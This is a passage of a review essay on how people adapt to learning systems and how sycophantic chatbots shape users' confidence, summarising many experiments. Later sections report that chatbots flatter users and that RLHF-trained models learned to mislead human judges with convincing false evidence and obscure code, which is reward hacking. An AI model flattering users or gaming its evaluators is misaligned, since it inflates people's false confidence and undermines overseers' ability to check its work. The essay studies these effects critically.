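Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Body, Two Minds*, strapped a robotic hand to the left forearms of 44 people with two working hands. The robotic hand closes its fingers by itself when the wearer brings it near a familiar object. The wearer nods to operate the tool and shakes their head to release it. After 5 to 10 minutes of practice, participants did three rounds of the same five tasks, which included drilling a hole and scooping ice cream. Their average time fell from 306 seconds to 251 and then to 235.

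None of the hand's policies learned anything during the study, so the system's training cannot explain the improvement. But Koczy and colleagues tested three versions of the policy, and each participant used a different one in each trial. If everyone had used the slowest version first and the fastest last, the 31-second difference between those versions could have produced nearly half of the 71-second fall. The researchers therefore spread the six possible orders almost evenly across participants, a technique called counterbalancing, so that each trial had a similar mix of versions.

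Because the policy changed every time, participants must have learned something that helped with all three versions. Koczy and colleagues think it was mainly how to position the robotic hand so that it would grasp properly. Participants may also have become faster at the tasks themselves. This can't be ruled out because no comparison group repeated the tasks without the robotic hand.

Koczy and colleagues conclude that users' learning contributed more than differences between policies did. That holds for speed but not for success, because the most reliable policy completed 93.6% of tasks and the least reliable 83.6%, while the success rate across all policies rose only from 84.5% in the first trial to 89.1% in the last.

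At the end, 43 participants named a favourite policy. 22 chose the one they had used last and only 8 the one they had used first, although counterbalancing had made the first and last policies about equally good on average. They may have remembered the last one best, or given it credit for their own improvement. Experienced users could also credit an assistant for their own improvement when they rate it, and training on their ratings would then reinforce whatever the assistant was doing when they became skilled.

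### Letting both sides learn

In co-adaptation, the person and the system adjust to each other at the same time. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) studied this with 12 people who used a mouse to steer a cursor to targets. The software rotated the mouse's direction by a random angle, so pushing the mouse up might send the cursor down and to the left. After every ten attempts, the software scored the current angle and tried another, without knowing where the targets were.

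The score is the mutual information between the person's command $x$ and the change on the screen from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$I(x;(s,s'))=H(x)-H(x\mid s,s')$$

$H$ is entropy, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier. The score is high when people use a wide range of commands and each command has a recognisable effect. Reinforcement learning on this score took less than 30 minutes to find angles that people could use well. Participants who had initially wandered off course now moved almost straight to the targets.

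Each participant also made ten attempts with each of five random angles, which showed how well people could steer when the software wasn't adapting to them. Reddy and colleagues varied whether this part came before or after the adaptive part, so general practice or tiredness should not explain the difference. But as the software settled on an angle, participants practised with nearly the same one for longer than the ten attempts they had with each random angle. To measure how much people can achieve by adapting alone, the experiment would need a group that kept one random angle for all 300 attempts.

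The software usually settled on either no rotation or a full reversal, which people find easy to compensate for, so a reversed mouse can score well because the person has adapted to it.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive. Their formula does not always reward making users predictable, however, because it adds $H(x)-H(x\mid s)$ to $H(x\mid s)-H(x\mid s,s')$, and the noise term $H(x\mid s)$ cancels out. If four commands move a cursor in four different directions, someone who always picks the right command for a randomly placed target scores 2 bits, and so does someone who presses buttons at random. In the cursor experiment, the score still tracked performance closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87, perhaps partly because confused users got stuck at the edges of the screen, where many commands have the same effect.

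Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, avoid this problem in a system that sends signals to a person, for example to help them find a lost phone. The system knows the phone's location, $\theta$, and learns signals that maximise

$$I(a;\theta\mid s)=H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,\theta)$$

where $a$ is the person's action. If the phone is equally likely to be in any of four directions, a person who understands the signals and walks straight to it scores 2 bits. Someone who wanders at random scores 0, and so does someone who always walks north. This reward does favour predictability, but only once the phone's location is known. It gives the system no reason to narrow what the person does overall.

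The time horizon also affects these rewards. Reddy and colleagues applied their score to earlier data from a game in which players land a spacecraft and an assistant prevents crashes by ignoring many of their commands. Players who did better had lower scores when the score was based only on the next moment, but higher scores when it was based on the end of the game, because avoiding a crash gave them more influence over where they landed.

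### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

A person may also be learning what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated choice between options whose rewards are unknown at first. Each time, the person requests an option, and the assistant, which can't observe the rewards, decides which option to provide. The person then finds out how good it is.

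Suppose Alice's usual lunch gives her 0.5 points of enjoyment, while lentil soup gives her 1 point 70% of the time and nothing otherwise. She tries the soup once, then always requests whichever lunch has the better average so far. The first bowl has a 30% chance of giving her nothing, in which case she never asks for soup again. An assistant that serves whatever she requests most often will then serve the usual lunch indefinitely, and she will get an average of 0.2 points less per meal than she would from soup.

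Chan and colleagues prove that that assistant's rule can fail permanently with someone who, like Alice, is still learning her tastes, because it treats her early bad luck as a settled preference. The rule would work well if Alice already knew her tastes and made only occasional mistakes, since her most frequent request would eventually be the best option.

A better assistant would sometimes serve Alice soup even when she had not asked for it, at longer and longer intervals. Her averages would then approach the true ones. Chan and colleagues prove that this method works if the person requests the option with the best average more often than any other. In one version of their model, where the assistant could act or let the person choose, the best strategy was similar. The assistant first exposed the person to the options, then watched what they chose, and finally repeated the option it judged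 best.

Chan and colleagues also find that someone who chooses well alone is not always easier to help. A person who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one keeps abandoning good options when choosing alone. But the assistant can infer from each request whether the last result was good, so the two together can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward. A more careful learner might ignore one bad result, and the assistant would never find out about it.

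To separate human learning from the assistant's contribution, researchers can simulate the same learner alone, with an assistant that models the person's learning, and with one that assumes the person already knows their tastes. Chan and colleagues also trained assistants with one kind of learner and tested them with another. This check is important because nobody knows exactly how a real user learns.

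The assistant in this model is meant to influence people, and that influence is easy to defend because their enjoyment of each option stays fixed. Eating more soup changes only what Alice knows. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, in which consuming something a person likes makes them like it more, eating the same soup would change her preferences. Her orders would look similar in both cases. Asking her to rate each bowl could help tell them apart, because under Chan and colleagues' assumptions her average enjoyment should stay at 0.7 however much soup she eats.

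### From control tasks to conversation

*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) tabulates 77 studies published before January 2024. Their tasks include search and rescue, carrying a table with a robot, and training a robot waiter, and many of the studies had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers often use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, so a study's title does not reliably show who adapted to whom. The review excluded research centred on computational linguistics, so it is a poor guide to chatbots.

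The basic controls carry over. A researcher can give people a frozen assistant, vary the order in which they use different versions, and include a version that has not adapted to anyone. A chatbot's behaviour can also drift as its memory changes, so the researcher has to clear the memory or hold it constant as well as freeze the weights.

Success is harder to measure in conversation than in a cursor task because it often depends on the user's approval, which the assistant may have changed. A cursor's distance from its target does not depend on what the user thinks of the software. Bad advice can take weeks to cause trouble, so users may also adapt to an assistant's pleasant habits well before they discover its faults.

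Counterbalancing also becomes less reliable, because it assumes that using version A first affects version B's results as much as using B first affects A's. Suppose new users rate a plain assistant 6 out of 10 and a flattering one 7. After a month of flattery, they find the plain one cold and rate it 5, while a month with the plain one does not change how they rate the flattering one. If half the users start with each assistant, the flattering one averages 7 and the plain one 5.5, a gap of 1.5 points compared with 1 point for new users.

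The extra half point comes from a change in the users, which a study of preference shaping should detect. The researcher could do this by adding a group that uses the plain assistant for both months. If that group still gives the plain assistant a 6, the flattery caused the lower rating from people who had the flattering assistant first. The lower rating might be a brief reaction to the contrast, so the researcher would have to ask them again later.

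### People who adapt on purpose

People also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to offers from other participants or from an AI, and told some of the responders that their choices would train an AI. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

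Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when this cost them money. An AI trained on their choices would therefore learn to reject unfair offers more often than the same people normally do. The participants kept behaving this way after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything, which looks more like habit than calculation.

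In these experiments, people changed their behaviour because they believed an AI was learning, even though no system had been trained to influence them. A company that compared users of an assistant that learns with users of one that does not could mistake this effect for preference shaping. To avoid this, both groups would need to believe the same thing about how the company uses their data. The reason for the change is unclear. Participants may have wanted to make the AI fair, or they may have behaved better because they felt watched. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that Treiman was running follow-up experiments on people's motives.

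Users of a personalised system have a more selfish reason to adapt, because their behaviour today affects what they get tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe a naive user as someone who reacts to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user instead chooses a way of behaving, $\pi$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

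where $Z_t$ is the item recommended at step $t$, $B_t$ is the user's reaction and $U$ is the resulting enjoyment. This has the same form as the assistant's own objective, with $T$ as the user's horizon. The expectation depends on how the user believes the algorithm works, whether or not the belief is correct.

For example, suppose that watching a cat video is worth 1 point to a user and skipping it is worth 0. The user believes that if they watch it, the next five videos will be cat videos worth 0.2 each, and if they skip it, the next five will be a mixture worth 0.6 each. Watching gives a total of 2 points and skipping gives 3, so a strategic user skips a video they would enjoy. If the same user believed that the algorithm ignored viewing, watching would give 4 points, so they would watch it. The user's tastes are the same in both cases, but someone inferring them from a log of views would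 think they were different.

To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They controlled which songs it recommended, so differences in behaviour could not come from the algorithm getting better. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end. Everyone first listened as they normally would, then randomly received one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned.

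People told that the algorithm mainly relied on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it mainly relied on listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed almost every measure of behaviour. Cen and colleagues argue from this that participants were not simply trying to please the researchers. The argument is fairly convincing, because someone who only wanted to please them would have less reason to behave differently when recommendations were on offer. The figure of 1.9 is harder to apply elsewhere, because it compares two groups given opposite instructions and most platforms do not explain so clearly what they measure.

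Nearly half of the participants reported acting strategically on platforms they normally used. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many of them. This differs from the conflict between impulses and considered wishes that Kleinberg and colleagues described, because strategic users may know exactly what they want and deliberately hide it.

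The same behaviour could distort an assistant's training. If a developer announced that its chatbot learned from thumbs-up ratings, people might give more of them even if the chatbot stayed the same. Strategic behaviour can also protect users. If Alice notices that thanking the assistant for a burger brings more burgers, she can stop thanking it. But she can resist only the influence she notices, and if she is wrong about how the assistant learns, she could encourage what she is trying to avoid.

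### When the interface changes the feedback

People's feedback can also change because a researcher or company collects it differently. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a simple driving game. Players lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these values first, then compared short stretches of driving.

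Two sensible ways to compare them are partial return, which is the points scored so far, and regret, which is the loss compared with the best possible play. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal. One driver makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves towards it, for a total of −3. The first driver has the higher partial return. But if both drive perfectly from there, the first will finish with 41 points and the second with 45, so the first driver's regret is 4 and the second's is 0.

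Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who judges by partial return prefers the first driver 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret does so 2% of the time, even though both value coins, moves and the goal identically. A training method that assumes the wrong way of judging can therefore infer the wrong values even from careful feedback.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people judge the way the training method assumed. In one experiment they displayed either the partial return or the regret of each stretch of behaviour, without telling people to use it. In another they taught people to calculate one or the other. Both methods brought people's choices closer to the intended model. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

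When people moved to a new game, those who had learned to use partial return still did so, but those who had learned to use regret showed no significant shift towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game was too tiring, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating.

The researchers deliberately made people more predictable to a learning algorithm, which did not require changing anyone's values. They measured the result by how well a preference model predicted people's choices. More predictable choices were not always more useful. Training people in the partial return model made their choices fit it better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to comparatively poor driving.

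The choice between these models matters most when raters compare sequences of actions. It matters little for most chatbot feedback, which concerns a single reply, but it could matter more as developers collect more ratings of whole conversations. One rater might add up how helpful each message was, while another might judge whether the user ended up in the best position to solve the problem.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and had to explain their choice for some pairs. In four cases per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One person had picked an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then defended a false answer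 that described Lucifer as a planet.

Participants had already made their choice before the swap, and an ordinary rating system would have recorded it correctly, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for training data. Some people also noticed the swap without objecting. Counting a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment shows that people often do not hold a judgement firmly enough to defend it a moment later, but it does not show that the judgement was wrong.

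In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public set of human preferences and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between better and worse replies for a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Accuracy on the usual test barely changed when the damage was moderate, because reversing labels can shrink the score gap without changing which reply ranks higher. For example, if people prefer one reply to another 80% of the time and 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, the first reply still wins 62% of comparisons, but the score gap implied by the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

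Wu links the two experiments by arguing that people construct many preferences while answering, instead of recalling a stored opinion. This is plausible for replies that a rater has never seen before, but the experiments do not measure how many real labels would change if the same raters labelled the same replies again. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but different people gave those labels, so some of the disagreement could come from stable differences in taste.

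Both lines of research make it harder to treat the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ as a fixed measure of what people want, because a change in wording or display can alter the score even if people's values don't change. Tests for preference shaping have the same problem, since a changed answer might reflect a new preference, a different way of judging, or an opinion the person formed only when asked.

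False feedback can also create a real preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who were misinformed about which faces they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. Wu did not test whether the swapped chatbot replies had a similar effect. If they can, an assistant that has a wrong record of what Alice likes might gradually change her preferences to match it by telling her that she had expressed them.

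## Experiments on over-confidence

People are over-confident when they are surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies. To measure this, researchers ask people questions and have them state how likely each of their answers is to be right. Someone who is 80% sure on average and right 60% of the time is over-confident by 20 percentage points.

A rise in confidence alone does not show over-confidence. If someone's confidence exceeds their accuracy by 20 points, and after consulting an assistant they are 85% sure and get 75% of the answers right, the gap has shrunk to 10 points. An average can also hide over-confidence on some questions. If someone is 70% sure of every answer, and is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of an equal number of hard ones, the average gap is zero, but they are over-confident by 20 points on the hard questions.

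Experiments with chatbots measure different kinds of confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) measured how sure people were of their answer to a puzzle. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured people's confidence in their own abilities by having them compare themselves with the average person on traits such as intelligence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how far people thought they had been in the right in a conflict. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence in the assistant by having people judge whether a model's answers were correct.

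These kinds of confidence can move in opposite directions, since someone who accepts a chatbot's correction may trust the chatbot more and themselves less. Some are also easier to check than others, because researchers can look up the answer to a puzzle but not who was right in a quarrel.

### How a careful reasoner becomes too sure

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic assistant can make people over-confident even if they have no bias towards their own ideas. This happens when the assistant chooses examples to fit what the user already thinks and the user takes them for an unbiased sample.

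Suppose a person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. The person considers "any even numbers" (the true rule) and "consecutive even numbers" equally likely. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one in ten sequences of even numbers is consecutive. The person names one of the rules, and a sycophantic assistant replies with a new sequence that fits that rule.

If the person guesses the consecutive rule, the assistant might offer 8-10-12. That sequence is ten times as likely under the consecutive rule as under the true one, so a careful reasoner's belief in the consecutive rule should rise from 50% to 91%. A second such sequence raises it to 99%. The reasoner's only mistake is to assume that the assistant would have offered the same sequences after any other guess.

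If the person names the true rule, the assistant offers a random even sequence. Nine times in ten the sequence rules out the consecutive rule, but one time in ten it happens to be consecutive and lowers the person's belief in the true rule to 9%. On average, this belief rises to 91%.

Now suppose many people do this, and half of them name each rule. At first they are 50% sure and 50% of them are right, so they are not over-confident. After one reply they are on average 91% sure of the rule they named, but only half of them named the right one, so they are over-confident by 41 points. Their average belief in the true rule is still 50%, because the shifts towards it and away from it cancel out.

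Batista and Griffiths prove that this cancellation is general. Let $p(h\mid d_0)$ be a person's belief in hypothesis $h$ after the starting evidence $d_0$. The person states a hypothesis $h^*$ drawn from those beliefs, and the assistant produces an example $d_1$ that fits it. Averaged over hypotheses and examples, the person's new belief in $h$ is

$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0)$$

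The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the sum after it is the probability that the assistant produces $d_1$. That sum equals the denominator, so the two cancel, leaving $p(h\mid d_0)$ multiplied by the total probability of all examples, which is 1. The group as a whole learns nothing, but each individual who keeps receiving examples of one hypothesis becomes more confident in it.

An unbiased assistant would draw its examples from the true rule, whatever the person had guessed. Each sequence would then have a 90% chance of disproving the consecutive rule, and three sequences would all fail to disprove it only one time in a thousand.

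The argument assumes the user does not know that the assistant always finds a sequence to fit the guess. A user who knew this would expect 8-10-12 under either rule and would stay at 50%. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a separate model in which even an ideally rational user spirals into a false belief, as each round of agreement leads to a bolder claim. Models like these show that users can become over-confident without being foolish. Experiments can test whether real users allow for flattery.

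### Testing the argument with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people to solve a version of this puzzle with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, then received another sequence. The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

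| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People whose chatbot confirmed their guesses were more confident than people whose chatbot disconfirmed them, by about one standard deviation (1.04), which is large for a psychology experiment. The difference in how often the two groups found the rule could have been due to chance. The uninstructed chatbot also raised confidence, although only about one in 17 of the people who used it found the rule, compared with five times as many among people who saw random sequences.

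A fifth group used a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking but no instructions on how to choose sequences. These people found the rule 11.8% of the time, no less often than people with the uninstructed chatbot. In this task, the choice of sequences seems to matter more than praise.

The fall of 57 points in the random group is hard to interpret. If the 30% who found the rule neither gained nor lost confidence, everyone else must have lost about 80 points on average, on a 100-point scale. Some participants may have rated the guess that the latest sequence had just disproved instead of a new one. Also, 16.1% of this group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Comparing the uninstructed chatbot with the one that contradicted people's guesses gives a smaller estimate, 0.87 standard deviations.

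The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot. Some of the rise in confidence might have happened anyway, because people in the original 1960 version of the puzzle mostly tested sequences that fitted their own guesses. Looking for confirmation is also misleading in this puzzle because the natural first guess is a special case of the true rule, so any sequence that fits the guess also fits the rule. When a guess is wrong in other ways, an example chosen to fit it could expose the mistake.

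### Politics, self-image and quarrels

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased, which suggests that they do not correct for flattery in the way that would protect them in the puzzle.

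After talking about politics with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about politics does not make people more intelligent, so this looks like a rise in over-confidence about ability. Greater certainty about a political opinion is harder to classify as over-confidence, because there is usually no correct answer to compare the opinion with. The study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

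Rathje and colleagues also separated the effect of the facts chatbots presented from the effect of their warmth. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. This supports the idea that selective evidence, rather than flattery itself, makes people more certain.

Ordinary chatbots may not be one-sided enough to have this effect on political views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Only the more explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable versions sometimes shifted these attitudes.

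In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where users had voted that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Each participant then read either a reply that endorsed the person's behaviour or one that agreed with the vote. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

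On a seven-point scale, people who read the sycophantic reply to an imagined dispute rated themselves 2.0 points more in the right than people who read the non-sycophantic reply. In live conversations about real disputes, the gap was 1.0 point. The sycophantic version also reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship (for instance, by apologising) by 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 in the real ones. People still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

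The live result is the better guide to everyday use, and the effect is still substantial for a single conversation. But neither experiment had a group that received no advice. In the imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the Reddit voters, so the 2.0-point gap combines the effects of praise and criticism. For example, praise could have raised the rating by half a point while criticism lowered it by one and a half.

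No outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, and a critical chatbot could have made them doubt themselves too much. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance changes how justified people feel, but not how much of the difference is over-confidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

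### When agreeable advice improved people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann included the group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money and sharing money with a stranger. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, then made their final choice either without advice, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar conversation with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

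The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. If participants took these arguments at face value, those on opposite sides should have moved further apart.

Without advice, participants who leaned towards opposite choices ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without advice.

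After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were also more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. Their errors in the tasks with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least part of the extra confidence was justified. These figures are not enough to tell whether over-confidence rose or fell, because a standard deviation of certainty and a standard deviation of error are different units. That would require comparing how certain people were with how often they were right.

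The results for the more sycophantic chatbot come closer to showing over-confidence, because it raised certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did and reduced errors less. The difference in errors was not always statistically significant, however, so the evidence is weak.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how sure they were of their exact choice, and also how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side of a midpoint. The ordinary chatbot did not reliably make people surer of the side they had leaned towards. People felt more certain after the conversation, but apparently not because the chatbot had reinforced their initial leaning.

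Their explanation is that the chatbot mixed its agreement with useful information. Someone leaning towards one option has probably thought less about the arguments for the other, so even a few of those arguments can make a difference. The ordinary chatbot's advice mostly supported one option but usually included some arguments for the other. In the number puzzle, a chatbot that kept offering sequences that fit the person's guess gave them nothing that could correct it. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies.

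The choice of tasks may also explain some of this. Few people's self-respect depends on a tax estimate, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or pride is at stake, as in politics or a family quarrel. Their result is still the best evidence on ordinary decisions, because it covers many tasks chosen in advance and compares using the chatbot with having no chatbot.

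### An experiment that found little effect on confidence

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used written instructions to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini and compared them with the default model. One version put accuracy before agreement, one was gently agreeable, and one agreed with users even at the expense of the facts. They tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four.

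| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions that changed the person's opinion | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Gently agreeable | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The chatbot versions differed greatly in how well they resisted pressure, but participants changed their opinions about equally often with each. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no reliable difference between versions. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the rise could have come simply from spending time on the question.

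The one notable difference was in how often discussions lowered people's confidence. The odds of a fall were about five times as high with the accuracy-first version as with the default, allowing for other factors. This estimate is uncertain because it compares roughly 21 falls with 5 (if the four groups were about equal in size), and because the overall test for differences between versions narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of outcomes examined. Falls were also more common with the strongly agreeable version than with the default, which would be surprising if agreement protects confidence.

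With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on confidence. The result is also consistent with the idea that default chatbots are already so agreeable that more flattery has little effect. On three sets of test questions where 50% would be neutral, the default model agreed with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time.

People's ratings of the chatbots fit this idea better. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the default on five-point scales of respect, satisfaction and trust, but did not rate the agreeable versions reliably higher than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one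 that did not take their side. People seem to dislike a chatbot that challenges them more than they enjoy extra flattery.

Training an assistant on approval would then discourage it from challenging its users, but would do less to make it increasingly sycophantic. However, Naveed and Fain's instructions changed warmth along with agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement.

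### Whether training produces the flattery

Most of these experiments instructed a chatbot to flatter people, so they show how flattery affects people but not whether reinforcement learning produces it. Shapira and colleagues' theory and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, both covered earlier, concern how training can increase sycophancy. Concluding that training on approval makes users over-confident requires combining that evidence with these experiments and assuming that trained flattery affects people the same way as instructed flattery.

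The amount of flattery is the easier part of this assumption to check. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with 54 other models. Their ordinary chatbot was fairly typical, but the one instructed to support the user's leaning was more sycophantic than all 54, so its results are weak evidence about current products.

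Chatbots without instructions to flatter are closer to the ones people use. GPT-5.1 behaved like a deliberately confirming chatbot in the number puzzle without any such instruction. But reinforcement learning was only one part of what its developer did to produce that behaviour. Batista and Griffiths suggest several other explanations. The model may have treated a stated guess as a request for support, or it may have favoured examples that continued the conversation coherently. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

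Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after it, as Wen and colleagues did in 2024. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then used reinforcement learning to raise each model's score. For the story questions, the score came from one of two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the score depended on passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the quick checks that people make.

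They then asked 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students with programming experience, to judge answers from before and after this training. The judges had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program, and did not know which model had produced each one.

The judges accepted the trained models' work more often, by 6 and 9 percentage points for the two kinds of story training and 14 for programs, but the work was barely more accurate. They also accepted wrong answers more often, with the rate rising from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% for the stories, and from 30% to 48% for the programs. Inattention does not seem to explain this, because the judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers. The trained story models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing false evidence, while the trained programming model wrote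 code that was harder to read.

Judges also stated how sure they were. For stories, they were more often completely sure that a wrong answer was right. For programs, the ratings are a poor measure of how sure judges were, because the payments rewarded exaggeration. At full confidence, a judge earned \$9 for a correct judgement and \$1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, the payments were \$4 and \$2. Someone who was 60% sure would therefore earn \$5.80 on average by claiming to be certain and \$3.20 by claiming to be 75% sure. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

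The training had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories at all. Because the model could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

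Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the sign of reward hacking, a rising score with falling accuracy. When they removed the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so something else they had changed, perhaps the choice of model, must also have mattered. They did not repeat the tests with human judges.

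The programming result is more reliable, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The result still depends on only ten judges and on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate human checking.

Wen's team responded in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that people in a hurry cannot check long documents either. The point about people is a good one, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report they have not read is in much the same position as that reward model. But it does not justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer, which most developers would try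 to avoid.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. When a model cannot find the right answer and the scorer cannot check, training on the score can teach the model to be convincing rather than correct. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and add that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback, but they doubt that these experiments show how often it happens in ordinary training with paid annotators.

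Wen and colleagues also tested a detection method that almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which suggests caution about using deliberately created misbehaviour to study misbehaviour that arises unintentionally in training. If the two kinds of misleading code differ that much inside the model, flattery that a model is instructed to produce may also differ from flattery it learns in training in ways that matter to users.

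A direct test would randomly assign people to either no assistant or one of several versions that differ only in how much their training rewarded user approval, and measure both confidence and accuracy. Meta's three chatbots with different weights on heart reactions would have suited such a test, but Han and colleagues did not report users' confidence.

### How long the effects last

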